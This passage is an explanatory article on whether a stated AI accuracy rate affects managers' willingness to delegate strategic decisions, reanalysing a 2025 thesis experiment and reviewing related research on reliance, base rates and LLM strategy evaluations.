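# Does a Stated Accuracy Rate Change Whether Managers Delegate Strategic Decisions to AI?

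## What is being asked, and how delegation is measured

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast sales, compare markets and recommend courses of action, and some AI systems can also carry out the work that follows. Developers and vendors often cite a system's accuracy rate, the share of cases in which it gives the right answer. Researchers have seldom tested whether this figure affects managers' willingness to delegate strategic decisions to AI. Strategic decisions are rare, costly and hard-to-reverse choices about a firm's direction, such as whether to enter a market or close a plant.

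Suppose a senior executive at a multinational company must decide whether to enter a new market. She can make the decision herself or leave it to an AI system that other companies already use, and she will answer for the outcome either way. The vendor tells her how accurate the system is. Lennart Samland's *Quando os Decisores Delegam Decisões Estratégicas à IA?* (2025), a master's thesis on when decision-makers delegate strategic decisions to AI, gave survey participants cases like this with a stated accuracy of either 80% or 99%, and detected no significant effect on their willingness to delegate.

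The question has become more practical now that firms give real work to AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks with many steps. Even if an agent can research a market, build the financial model and draft the entry plan, the firm still has to decide who makes the final choice. Strategy scholars have also taken up the subject. The first 2026 issue of *Strategy Science* opens with *Can AI Do Strategy?* by Csaszar, Lee and colleagues. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a randomised experiment in which 976 managers worked on strategy with a team of AI agents, with general AI assistance or without AI.

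An accuracy rate is often the main evidence a buyer has about an AI system. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, noted that decision-makers increasingly receive a system they cannot inspect and one measure of its performance, usually accuracy. If managers trust that number too much, firms will delegate decisions based on tests that may not apply to those decisions. If managers ignore it, they may keep rejecting a system that would choose better than they do.

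### Four kinds of accuracy

"Accuracy" can refer to at least four different quantities. Suppose a vendor sells a system that predicts whether a market entry will break even within three years. The developers kept 500 past entries by consumer-goods firms out of the data they used to build the system. The vendor tested it on those entries and it was right in 450, so the vendor advertises 90%. This is the *stated accuracy*, the success rate that someone tells the user the system has. Some researchers call it communicated accuracy.

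The executive's company makes industrial machinery, and in that setting the system is right in only 75% of cases. This rate, for the setting where the company uses the system, is its *realised accuracy*. Nobody at the company knows this number yet. The executive has seen the outcomes of five of the system's predictions, three of which were correct, so its *observed accuracy* for her is 60%. When a colleague asks how often she thinks the system is right, she says about 70%. This belief is the *perceived accuracy*.

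Stated and realised accuracy can differ because, as Yin and colleagues explain, the data on which developers test a system may look very different from the cases it handles in use. Observed accuracy can differ from realised accuracy by chance alone. A system that is right 75% of the time will get three or fewer out of five independent cases right about 37% of the time, so the 60% the executive observed gives her little reason to think the system's accuracy is below 75%.

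In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with a simulated AI system whose accuracy the researchers fixed for each task. As results came in, participants revised their beliefs about the system's accuracy in the right direction, but roughly half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, would require. Whether they accepted the system's output or acted alone depended more on these beliefs than on their confidence in themselves. A stated accuracy rate therefore probably affects delegation mainly by changing perceived accuracy, although a manager might also value it as something to show the board.

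Experimenters can vary a model's stated accuracy while holding its observed accuracy constant. Yin and colleagues asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a machine-learning model, a program that learns patterns from past data. Some participants read that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, while others received no figure. All participants then saw the same predictions, and 80% of those in the first half of the experiment were correct. Every stated figure was true, because the researchers had built four models that achieved those scores on a separate set of 500 cases. All four models gave identical answers on the forty cases that participants saw. A true accuracy rate can therefore be a poor guide to how accurate a model is on a particular user's cases.

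### Delegation and reliance

*Delegation* means letting the system make the final decision. *Reliance* means following the system's advice, or giving it some weight, while keeping the final decision. An executive who reads the system's forecast and then makes up her own mind is relying on it to some degree. If she commits the company to whatever the system chooses, she has delegated the decision.

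Most of the research concerns reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found that every definition of reliance in this literature leaves the final decision to the human. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review from organisational psychology, also covers only systems that advise. It excludes "performative" AI, which acts by itself, and the intermediate case, in which a system acts unless a human overseer steps in. Many firms may well use agents in this intermediate way, which fits neither definition neatly.

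Researchers also use the term "delegation" differently. Biswas and colleagues define it as a transfer of decision authority, but they count participants as delegating whenever they accept the AI's output instead of acting independently. A person who can read an answer before accepting it still has authority over the decision, so this behaviour is closer to reliance by the definitions above.

There are good reasons to doubt that findings about advice also hold for delegation. A manager who receives advice can compare it with her own view and reject it if it looks absurd, but one who delegates in advance gives up that check. A manager can also move a sales forecast part of the way towards the system's number, depending on how much she trusts it, but she cannot split a decision about whether to enter a market in the same way. People are also attached to their own judgement. In *Algorithm appreciation*,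 Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, but that this preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compares taking advice from an AI with delegating to it. In the experiment, 72 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of them saw the AI's prediction and could adopt it in place of their own. The other half had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it, which the researchers call blind delegation and regard as a stricter test of trust. The two halves chose the AI at similar rates, but this is weak evidence that taking advice and delegating are alike. The experiment had eight groups of only nine people,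 and a wrong answer cost two cents. The rate for the half who saw the prediction also covers only the cases in which they disagreed with the AI, while the rate for the other half covers every case.

### Measures

The simplest measure is a rating scale. Samland asked participants how likely they were to leave the decision to the AI, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 5 ("extremely likely"). Such self-reports measure *willingness to delegate*. Samland considered a yes-or-no question but chose the scale because a real executive would want far more information before committing either way, and because a scale captures degrees of opinion. However, a rating of 3 doesn't show whether the participant would delegate the decision. A higher accuracy rate that moves the average answer from 2.4 to 2.8 might not change any decisions.

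Trust ratings can also differ from behaviour. Zhang and colleagues preferred to record behaviour because earlier work had suggested that self-reported trust predicts it poorly, and Raees and Papangelis criticise trust ratings in general for the same reason. But Yin and colleagues measured both, with trust rated from 1 to 10, and found much the same pattern in each.

A delegation rate avoids the problem by measuring the share of cases in which people actually hand over the decision. It requires a task that people can repeat many times with real outcomes, and market entry is not such a task.

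When the system gives advice, researchers often report an agreement rate and a switching rate. The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the system's. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopts the system's answer. Suppose a manager judges 20 proposals, initially agrees with the system on 14, and changes her mind on three of the other six. Her agreement rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%, and her switching rate is three out of six, or 50%. If she had ignored the system, her agreement rate would still have been 70%, which is why Zhang and colleagues treat switching as the stricter measure.

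For numerical estimates the usual measure is the *weight of advice*. A person makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise. The measure expresses how far she moved as a share of the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the executive expects first-year sales of €40 million in the new market. The AI system forecasts €60 million, and she revises her estimate to €48 million. She has moved €8 million across the €20 million gap between her first estimate and the forecast, so the weight of advice is 8/20, or 0.4. A value of 0 means she ignored the system, and a value of 1 means she adopted its number. When an adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised, moving halfway (a weight of 0.5) gives the most accurate estimates on average. People typically give advice a weight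 of only 0.30 to 0.35, according to the research that Logg and colleagues summarise.

The description of an adviser affects the weight of advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, reports an average shift of 32% when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. An accuracy rate is one such description, so these figures give some reason to expect that stating one would affect how much people rely on advice. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, an accounting study, uses the same measure to compare managers' reliance on human and algorithmic advice, with and without an accuracy rate. But the weight of advice applies to the sales forecast behind a market entry, not to the choice of whether to enter.

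### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm aversion* means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who showed that people were less likely to choose an algorithm over a less accurate human forecaster after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation*, a term Logg and colleagues coined in 2019, means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. In one of their experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, and everyone received the same advice of 163 pounds. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when people were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people.

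The findings conflict less than the names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that others have cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, although participants in its control conditions chose the algorithm more often than a human forecast. The two lines of work also measure different things, so a manager could give an algorithm's forecast more weight than a consultant's and still refuse to let the algorithm decide.

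### How to read the experiments

Several of the studies that bear on strategic decisions are vignette experiments, in which participants read a short hypothetical case and the researcher varies its details at random. Samland used a 2×2 design, which varies two details with two versions each. The AI system was either 99% or 80% accurate, and the decision was either a market entry with purely financial consequences or the closure of a manufacturing site, where local people would lose their jobs. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations (a between-subjects design), so nobody could compare 80% with 99% and adjust their answer. Because participants were assigned at random, the groups should differ systematically only in what they read. The design can also show whether the accuracy rate matters more or less when jobs are at stake, which is called an interaction.

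Two groups of people would rarely give exactly the same average answer, even if the accuracy rate had no effect. A significance test therefore calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if there were no true effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. When Zhang and colleagues compared visible and hidden predictions, p was 0.643, so a difference at least that large would be common if hiding the prediction had no effect.

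A *null result* is a test that fails to detect an effect. The effect may still exist, because the result depends heavily on the number of participants. Suppose 50 people read that a system is 80% accurate and another 50 read that it is 99% accurate, and their average willingness to delegate is 2.6 and 2.9 on a five-point scale. With a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1.2), p is about 0.21, a null result. With 400 people in each group, the same averages and spread would give a p-value below 0.001. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with a set probability, conventionally 80%. For the smaller study, it is about two-thirds of a point, more than twice the difference in the example.

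The size of the gap between stated accuracies also matters. Yin and colleagues detected no difference between stated accuracies of 60% and 90% among people who had seen a model get only 55% of cases right. They did find a difference in a further experiment that compared 50% with 90%, and suggested that the original gap had been too small for its effect to be detected with a sample of that size.

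## The 2025 experiment on strategic decisions and its null result

Samland found no earlier study of how a stated accuracy rate affects corporate decisions. Most work on algorithm aversion dealt with errors that people had seen an algorithm make, and most work on AI and ethical decisions came from healthcare and the military. Samland used this related research to form three hypotheses. The first was that people would be less willing to delegate a strategic decision to an AI system with a lower stated accuracy. The second was that they would be less willing to delegate a decision that raised an ethical problem. The third was that a low accuracy rate would reduce their willingness more when the decision raised such a problem.

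The results partly supported the hypothesis about ethics and supported neither hypothesis about accuracy. However, the analysis covered only 146 people, so it could easily have missed an effect that would matter to a company.

### The scenario

All participants took the role of the senior executive and read that the decision would have serious consequences for others and for themselves. Samland told them that other companies already used the AI system, so that they would not dismiss it as untested. The scenario made participants accountable whether or not they delegated the decision, because some ethicists argue that AI leaves nobody clearly accountable for a machine's choice.

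The scenario then gave one of two accuracy rates, 99% or 80%, and one of two decisions. The 99% figure came from medicine, where some diagnostic systems reach that level, although Samland acknowledged that companies did not yet use comparably accurate systems for their own decisions. The lower figure still had to look moderately high, because participants might all refuse to delegate to a system they thought useless. A system with 80% accuracy makes twenty times as many mistakes as one with 99% accuracy.

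After rating their willingness to delegate, participants answered two attention checks that required them to recall the type of decision and the AI's accuracy. They then rated their agreement with two statements, "I trust AI systems to make fair decisions" and "I consider AI systems to generally make more rational decisions than humans", and gave their age, gender, education and experience with AI. The survey took about three minutes.

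### The participants

Samland recruited participants on 27 March 2025 through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. After discarding 19 incomplete or timed-out responses, Samland had the planned 200 within half an hour. Samland then excluded 53 people who failed at least one attention check and one who left the age question blank, leaving 146 participants.

Participants only had to be adults who spoke English. Their average age was 32. Sixty-six had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and 40 had no education beyond high school. Asked about their experience with AI-based decision-making, 90 said they had used only large language models such as ChatGPT, and 36 said they had broader experience.

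The participants were volunteers on a survey platform. Samland did not screen them for management experience and considers it safe to assume that the vast majority were not corporate decision-makers. He describes the sample as fully random, but only the assignment to the four groups was random. Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other but not with executives, who may know from experience how often confident forecasts fail, or may be more used to acting on them.

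### Results

Participants leaned slightly towards delegating the decision. Their average willingness was 3.205 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.174, and the most common answer was 4. Willingness was highest (3.514) among those who read about a 99% accurate system and a market entry, and lowest (2.762) among those who read about an 80% accurate system and a plant closure.

| Decision | Stated accuracy | Participants | Average willingness to delegate (1–5) |
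|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry | 99% | 37 | 3.51 |
| Market entry | 80% | 34 | about 3.44 |
| Plant closure | 99% | 33 | about 3.18 |
| Plant closure | 80% | 42 | 2.76 |

The two averages marked "about" are calculated from other figures in the thesis. An average of 3.205 across 146 people means the ratings add up to 468. The highest and lowest groups account for 130 and 116 of that, which leaves 222 for the other 67 people. Samland describes the averages as declining from group to group, in the order of the table. If so, people who read 99% gave ratings between 0.22 and 0.41 points higher, on average, than people who read 80%. In a linear regression on the same data in an earlier thesis, accuracy and type of decision together explained 4.99% of the variation in answers (the adjusted R²). The averages in the table fit that figure, which narrows the gap to about 0.29 points.

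For the main analysis, Samland used ordered logistic regression. This method treats the ratings as ordered steps, without assuming that the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 4 to 5. For each step *j* on the scale, the simplest model is:

log [P(rating above *j*) / P(rating of *j* or below)] = *a*ⱼ + *b*₁ × accuracy + *b*₂ × ethics

"Accuracy" equals 1 for people who read 80% and 0 for people who read 99%. "Ethics" equals 1 for the plant closure and 0 for the market entry. A negative *b*₁ would mean that the lower figure reduced the odds of a higher rating. Samland estimated six versions of the model. Three included accuracy and ethics as separate effects, without an interaction term. Of these, one had no control variables, one controlled for the fairness and rationality ratings, and one had every control. The other three added an interaction term to each of these versions.

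The accuracy coefficient was negative in all six models, as Samland had predicted, but it was never statistically significant. The ethics coefficient was also negative in all six, but it was significant at the 5% level only in the simplest model and at the 10% level in three others. The interaction was never significant. It was negative without control variables, which would mean that a low accuracy rate deterred delegation more when the decision was the closure, but it turned positive when Samland added fairness and rationality as controls.

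Samland writes that the ethics effect holds only until the interaction term enters the model, which makes the effect sound more fragile than it is. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that when a model contains an interaction and codes both details as 0 or 1, each coefficient measures the effect of one detail when the other equals 0. The ethics coefficient in Samland's interaction models therefore describes only the 70 people who read 99%. The closure lowered average willingness by about 0.33 points in that group and by about 0.68 points among those who read 80%. A smaller difference in half the sample can easily lose significance even if the average effect of the closure is real.

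Samland also compares the size of the coefficients and suggests that the ethical side of a decision matters more than accuracy. The data are too limited to support this ranking. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes the common mistake of inferring that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. A more direct test is to compare people whose only deterrent was the low accuracy rate (80%, market entry) with people whose only deterrent was the ethical problem (99%, plant closure). Their averages differ by about 0.26 points, and the standard error of that difference (how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another) is about 0.28.

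Willingness to delegate was most strongly associated with general attitudes to AI. People who trusted AI to be fair were more willing to delegate, and the association was significant at the 1% level in every model that included this rating. Belief in AI's rationality had a weaker association in the same direction. When Samland added the two ratings to the simplest model, the adjusted R² rose from about 5% to about 38%. Age, gender and familiarity with AI had no significant association with willingness.

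Samland recommends teaching people about the fairness and rationality of AI systems to make them more willing to delegate. But the experiment did not vary whether participants believed AI was fair or rational. People who like AI may agree with any favorable statement about it, and someone who has just said she would let an AI close a factory may call AI fair to be consistent with that answer.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

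Samland did not report a power calculation, but the group sizes and the spread of answers are enough to make one. Across both decisions, 70 people read 99% and 76 read 80%. The standard error of the difference between their averages is:

1.174 × √(1/70 + 1/76) ≈ 0.194

Gelman explains that a study has an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The minimum detectable effect here is therefore 2.8 × 0.194, or about 0.54 points on the five-point scale. That is much larger than the gap of about 0.29 points in the data, and larger than any gap in the possible range of 0.22 to 0.41. Part of the 0.29 arises because more of the people who read 80% had to decide on the closure, and adjusting for this imbalance reduces the gap to about 0.25. If the true effect were 0.3 points, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in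 three.

Calculations like these describe a study's design and cannot turn its null result into evidence for an effect. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) consider power calculated after data collection uninformative and recommend reporting effect estimates with confidence intervals. The method used to calculate a 95% confidence interval captures the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. For the unadjusted difference between the 99% and 80% accuracy conditions, the interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.67 points.

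The data are thus compatible with both no effect and an effect of two-thirds of a point, which would be larger than the difference of about 0.53 points between the market entry and the closure. They count against a very large effect, such as a full point on the scale. They also make it unlikely that most people like these participants would refuse the 80% system and accept the 99% one in similar scenarios.

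*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for in psychology. With the original sample of 100 people at each accuracy level, Samland would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The exclusions raised the minimum detectable effect to 0.46 standard deviations.

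Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. In this experiment, that would be about 0.23 points. To detect an effect of that size, researchers need about 393 people in each group, according to Naqvi and colleagues, or 786 in the final analysis. That is more than five times as many as Samland had. If participants failed attention checks at the same rate as Samland's, the researchers would have to recruit almost 1,100.

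Whether an effect that small is worth detecting depends on how it is distributed across people. If a higher accuracy rate moved everyone up by a quarter of a point, it might change few decisions. But the average would rise by the same amount if one person in eight moved from 2 (in effect, "somewhat unlikely") to 4 and nobody else moved, and a vendor or a board would care about that. Naqvi and colleagues advise researchers to base their sample sizes on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, but nobody seems to have established what that difference is for willingness to delegate strategic decisions.

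The study had even less chance of settling whether accuracy matters more when jobs are at stake. In the table, average willingness was about 0.07 points lower at 80% than at 99% for the market entry, and 0.42 points lower for the closure. The interaction is the difference between the two, about 0.35 points. Because it combines four small groups, its standard error is about 0.39, twice that of the accuracy effect, and the minimum detectable interaction is about 1.1 points. The estimate changed sign when Samland added control variables, which is not surprising given this uncertainty. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. It would need sixteen times as many participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

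### Exclusions and control variables

The attention checks created a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. Samland gave them after participants had read the scenario, and one check tested whether participants remembered the accuracy rate, the detail that the experiment varied. Whether someone stayed in the analysis therefore depended partly on how well they remembered that rate.

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they may differ once people drop out for reasons connected with what they read. People who remember "99%" may differ from people who remember "80%", for example in how much they already trusted AI. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that excluding participants in this way can distort an estimate in either direction and by any amount. They found that 46.7% of experimental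 articles in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 excluded people, or adjusted the results, based on something measured after the treatment.

Samland planned for 50 people in each group. If Prolific recruited exactly that many, the checks removed 17 people from the group that read about a closure and a 99% accurate system, but only 7 from the group that read about a closure and an 80% accurate system. They removed 13 people from the market-entry group at 99% and 16 from the one at 80%. Losses this uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten, so they are only weak evidence that the scenarios affected who stayed in. Even if the losses had been equal, different kinds of people could have dropped out of each group.

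The exclusions also change the question the experiment answers, because the result describes only people who could recall the accuracy rate a few moments after reading it. A company that tells all its managers how accurate a system is will also reach managers who skim the page. If people who forgot the number had paid it little attention when they decided, including them would have narrowed the gap further, but the thesis contains no analysis of all 200 participants. Kane, Velez and Barabas propose a safer way to deal with inattention, in which everyone reads the same short passage and answers factual questions about it before the experiment begins. Researchers can then account for attentiveness without the treatment affecting who counts as attentive.

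The fairness and rationality ratings raise a similar problem, because participants gave them after reading the accuracy rate. If a 99% rate makes people think AI is more rational, and this belief makes them more willing to delegate, then controlling for the rationality ratings would remove part of the effect being measured. Samland tested whether the control variables differed between the groups and found no significant differences. This is mildly reassuring, but with 146 people the test could have missed modest differences.

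Blackwell et al. note that asking about attitudes before the treatment can change how participants interpret it, while asking afterward can bias the analysis. In this survey, asking beforehand whether AI is fair might have made participants more suspicious of the system they were about to read about.

Samland treats the models with fairness and rationality as more realistic because they explain much more of the variation in answers. But the simplest model is better for estimating the effect of a stated accuracy rate because it doesn't adjust for beliefs that the rate may have changed, though it still depends on the exclusions. The effect was not significant in that model either, so the null result does not depend on the choice of model.

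### What the scenarios leave open

The experiment compared a good system with a nearly perfect one. Every group received an accuracy rate, so the experiment cannot show whether stating a rate makes people more or less willing to delegate than saying nothing. It also did not test a system that was right 55% or 65% of the time. Samland had a sensible reason to avoid very low figures, but willingness to delegate might fall sharply somewhere below 80%. If participants thought they would choose correctly less than 80% of the time themselves, both systems would have seemed better than their own judgment.

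Each participant also saw only one accuracy rate. An executive choosing between two vendors might see 80% and 99% side by side, which would make the difference hard to overlook.

Participants knew that the company was imaginary, and Samland accepts that this may have made them less sensitive to risk. They could not lose money, a job or a reputation by choosing badly. An 80% accurate system might seem good enough in a three-minute survey but unacceptable when a real factory is at stake. However, people with more to lose might refuse to delegate at either accuracy rate, which would make the effect of stated accuracy smaller.

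Two problems make it hard to attribute the difference between the decisions to ethics. A market entry looks like a possible gain and a plant closure like a loss, and people often treat gains and losses differently even when the stakes are equal. The closure also had financial consequences besides the harm to local workers, so participants may have seen it as the bigger decision as well as the more ethically difficult one. Samland discussed both problems with a supervisor before running the survey, kept the design and listed them among the limitations. They affect the accuracy comparison much less, because people in both accuracy groups considered both decisions.

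### Samland's explanations

Samland offers several possible reasons why the accuracy rate had no significant effect. Samland thinks the most likely is that a lower number is too weak to trigger algorithm aversion, unlike an error that people see for themselves. Participants also had many details to absorb in little time, and a percentage provokes no strong emotion, so they may have settled for an answer that seemed good enough. Some may have ignored the figure because they didn't believe that any AI could be 99% accurate in a decision with an ethical side. Samland also cites research suggesting that managers use AI advice more to share blame than to make accurate decisions, although the scenario said that participants would be accountable either way.

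The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because Samland did not ask participants how accurate they thought the system was. If people who read 80% and people who read 99% believed it was about equally accurate, the stated rate had little effect on their beliefs. If their beliefs differed but their willingness to delegate did not, accuracy mattered little to the decision. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues on everyday tasks, people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were substantially more likely to delegate to it. If the same holds for strategic decisions, a stated accuracy rate that has no effect on delegation probably did not change what people believe about the AI's accuracy.

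## What an accuracy rate can mean for a strategic decision

A manager can fully believe a stated accuracy rate and still make the same choice at 80% as at 99%. A higher rate should change her choice only if it passes her threshold for delegating, which varies by manager and by decision.

### When a higher rate should change the choice

Let *p* be the probability that the AI system makes the right decision and *q* the probability that the manager does. The company gains *G* from a right decision and loses *L* from a wrong one. Deciding for herself costs the manager *t* in time and advisers' fees, and she values keeping control at *k*. Delegation is then worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *k*, and deciding for herself is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *t*. She should delegate if:

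(*p* − *q*)(*G* + *L*) + *t* > *k*

*G* and *L* appear together because replacing a wrong decision with a right one both earns the gain and avoids the loss.

Executives may value control for practical reasons rather than out of vanity. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) builds on a formal theory in which a strategy is useful because it guides everyone else's choices. In that theory, colleagues are more likely to plan around a strategy if the person who announces it also controls the main decisions. An executive who hands over a decision to AI may therefore find it harder to get the rest of the company to act on it.

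A market entry might have a gain of €30 million, a loss of €20 million and a decision cost of €0.5 million. If the manager is right 65% of the time, the left side of the rule is €8 million with an 80% accurate system and €17.5 million with a 99% accurate one. The last column of the table gives the break-even accuracy for delegation, *q* + (*k* − *t*)/(*G* + *L*).

| Manager's own accuracy | Value of control | 80% system | 99% system | Accuracy needed |
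|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | €3 million | Delegate | Delegate | 70% |
| 65% | €10 million | Keep | Delegate | 84% |
| 85% | €3 million | Keep | Delegate | 90% |
| 65% | €20 million | Keep | Keep | No rate is high enough |

Raising the stated accuracy from 80% to 99%, the two rates in Samland's experiment, should therefore change the decision only for people who require an accuracy between them. If few participants did, a yes-or-no question would have shown little effect even if everyone had used the figure correctly. But Samland's participants gave ratings, which could have risen even where the choice stayed the same, so the rule is a weaker explanation of that result.

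The *p* in the rule is the system's perceived accuracy, which may be well below the stated rate. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the vendor's tests don't apply to her market, in which case she would trust the system no more than a coin toss. A stated rate of 80% then becomes a perceived accuracy of 65%, and 99% becomes 74.5%. The manager in the first row of the table would now reject the 80% system and accept the 99% one. Some doubt about the vendor's tests can therefore make the stated rate matter more, although with enough doubt she would reject both systems.

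### Base rates and unequal errors

The rule treats all right decisions as equally valuable and all wrong ones as equally costly. This is rarely true of market entry, where entering a good market earns a profit but staying out of a bad one only avoids a loss. The base rate, or how often good opportunities occur, also matters. If only 5% of possible entries would succeed, a system that always advises against entry is 95% accurate but never finds an opportunity.

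Another system reviews 100 possible entries and recommends 13, of which four would succeed and nine would fail. It misses one success, so it makes ten mistakes and is 90% accurate. If a success earns €100 million and a failure costs €10 million, a company that follows this system makes €310 million, while one that follows the 95% accurate system makes nothing. If a success earns only €20 million, both accuracy rates stay the same, but the company loses €10 million by following the 90% accurate system and would do better to stay out of every market.

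*Precision* and *recall* describe such a system better than accuracy does. Precision is the share of its recommendations that succeed, here four out of 13, or 31%. Recall is the share of all successes that it finds, here four out of five, or 80%.

Venture capital has even lower base rates. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gave nine language models 9,000 anonymised profiles of startup founders and asked which had built hugely successful companies, for example one that sold for more than $500 million. Successful founders made up 9% of the profiles. GPT-4o had the best overall score. Of the founders it picked, 29.1% had succeeded (its precision), and it picked 16.2% of all the successful founders (its recall). These figures imply that GPT-4o was about 89% accurate, while a model that always predicted failure would have been 91% accurate.

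The overall score gives precision twice the weight of recall because Chen and colleagues consider a bad investment more costly than a missed one. An investor who depends on one or two very large successes might instead prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found 59% of the successful founders, although only 17.2% of its picks had succeeded.

Precision also depends on the base rate. Outside the dataset, only about 1.9% of startups at this stage become successes of this size. If GPT-4o's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same for these startups, only about 7% of its picks would succeed, compared with 29% in the dataset. That would still be slightly better than the 5.6% that Chen and colleagues report for top venture capital firms, but much lower than a buyer relying on the 29% figure would expect.

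### Why companies can rarely check the rate

A company that follows the 90% accurate system above sees how its 13 market entries turn out, but not what would have happened in the 87 markets it avoided. It can therefore calculate the system's precision, but not its recall or overall accuracy. A company that rejects some of the system's recommendations to enter doesn't see how those entries would have turned out either.

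The outcomes a company does see may take years to arrive. Chen and colleagues counted a startup as unsuccessful only if it had gone eight years without a major sale, stock-market listing or funding round, because these typically take eight to twelve years. On that timescale, a company that bought an AI system in 2026 could not fully judge the system's first recommendations until the mid-2030s, by which time the vendor would probably have replaced it several times.

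For some decisions, nobody ever finds out which choice was correct. Gans assumes that a correct choice exists but that no one knows it at the time. He quotes the economist Frank Knight's 1921 remark that such situations are "far too unique" for statistics to offer guidance. In these situations, managers with the same information can reasonably disagree.

A choice can also be right by itself and wrong for the company. In Gans's model, each decision earns revenue in two ways:

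revenue = *α* × (1 if the choice suits the market, otherwise 0) + the sum of *γ* × (1 if it fits with another of the company's decisions, otherwise 0)

Here *α* is the value of suiting the market and each *γ* is the value of fitting with one other decision. Choosing the best market might be worth €10 million, and choosing one that the existing factories can supply might be worth €15 million. A vendor could truthfully advertise 100% accuracy for a system that always finds the best market, but if the system ignores the factories, its choice may earn less than that of a manager who picks the second-best market and can supply it.

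### Expert agreement and quality ratings

When there is no track record to examine, researchers have often compared AI systems with experts. In an early example, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, had GPT-3.5 score 138 business plans from a startup competition on the same criteria as the competition's investor judges. The correlation between its scores and the judges' average scores was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The model agreed with the judges' average more closely than individual judges agreed with each other, probably in part because averages contain less noise than single opinions.

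However, a model's agreement with a group of experts doesn't show that it is accurate. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) point out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that the two may agree because they share the same biases. For example, if both overrate confident founders, they will make the same mistakes.

Ratings of quality have a similar weakness. In the other half of the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 read the problem each of ten startups wanted to solve and wrote the rest of the business plan. The 250 evaluators, all with investment experience, did not know which plans came from the model. They rated its plans 0.14 standard deviations higher than the founders' plans and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for a startup accelerator. The advantage came from startups the accelerator had rejected. Among those it had accepted, the model's plans and the founders' scored about the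 same. The ratings measure how promising a plan looks to investors, which matters for raising money, but nobody tested whether the model's plans would have worked.

*Beyond Black Boxes* also relied on ratings, in an experiment with 976 managers. In December 2024, each manager wrote a strategy for a profitable startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They then revised it alone, with GPT-4o or with a system of three AI agents built on the same model. Two experts scored every draft from 1 to 5 without knowing how the manager had produced it. Managers with GPT-4o improved their scores by about 0.26 points more than those who worked alone. Managers with the agents did not improve more on average, but their estimates of the startup's chance of success rose by 3.3 percentage points more. Among the 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience, the agents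 raised quality by 0.42 points, but this result comes from a small subgroup in an exploratory study.

Two AI models rated the same drafts. They rarely gave the same score as the experts. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But their average ratings of the first drafts correlated at 0.74 with the experts' ratings. The models and the experts ranked the strategies in much the same order but gave them different scores. If a company approved every strategy above a fixed score, its decisions could therefore depend heavily on who did the scoring.

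### Predictions about real ventures

Csaszar and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with real outcomes. They chose 30 technology projects that had launched on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, after the AI models' training data ended. The projects were still raising money, so the models could not have memorised the results. Each model read anonymous 500-word summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more money, covering every pair in both orders. Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons, each judging three pairs. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or the internet.

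The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best investor managed 67%, the managers' combined ranking 56% and the weakest investor 52%. Random guessing would give 50%. The model's advantage over the managers was statistically significant, while its advantage over the best investor fell just short of significance (p = 0.063).

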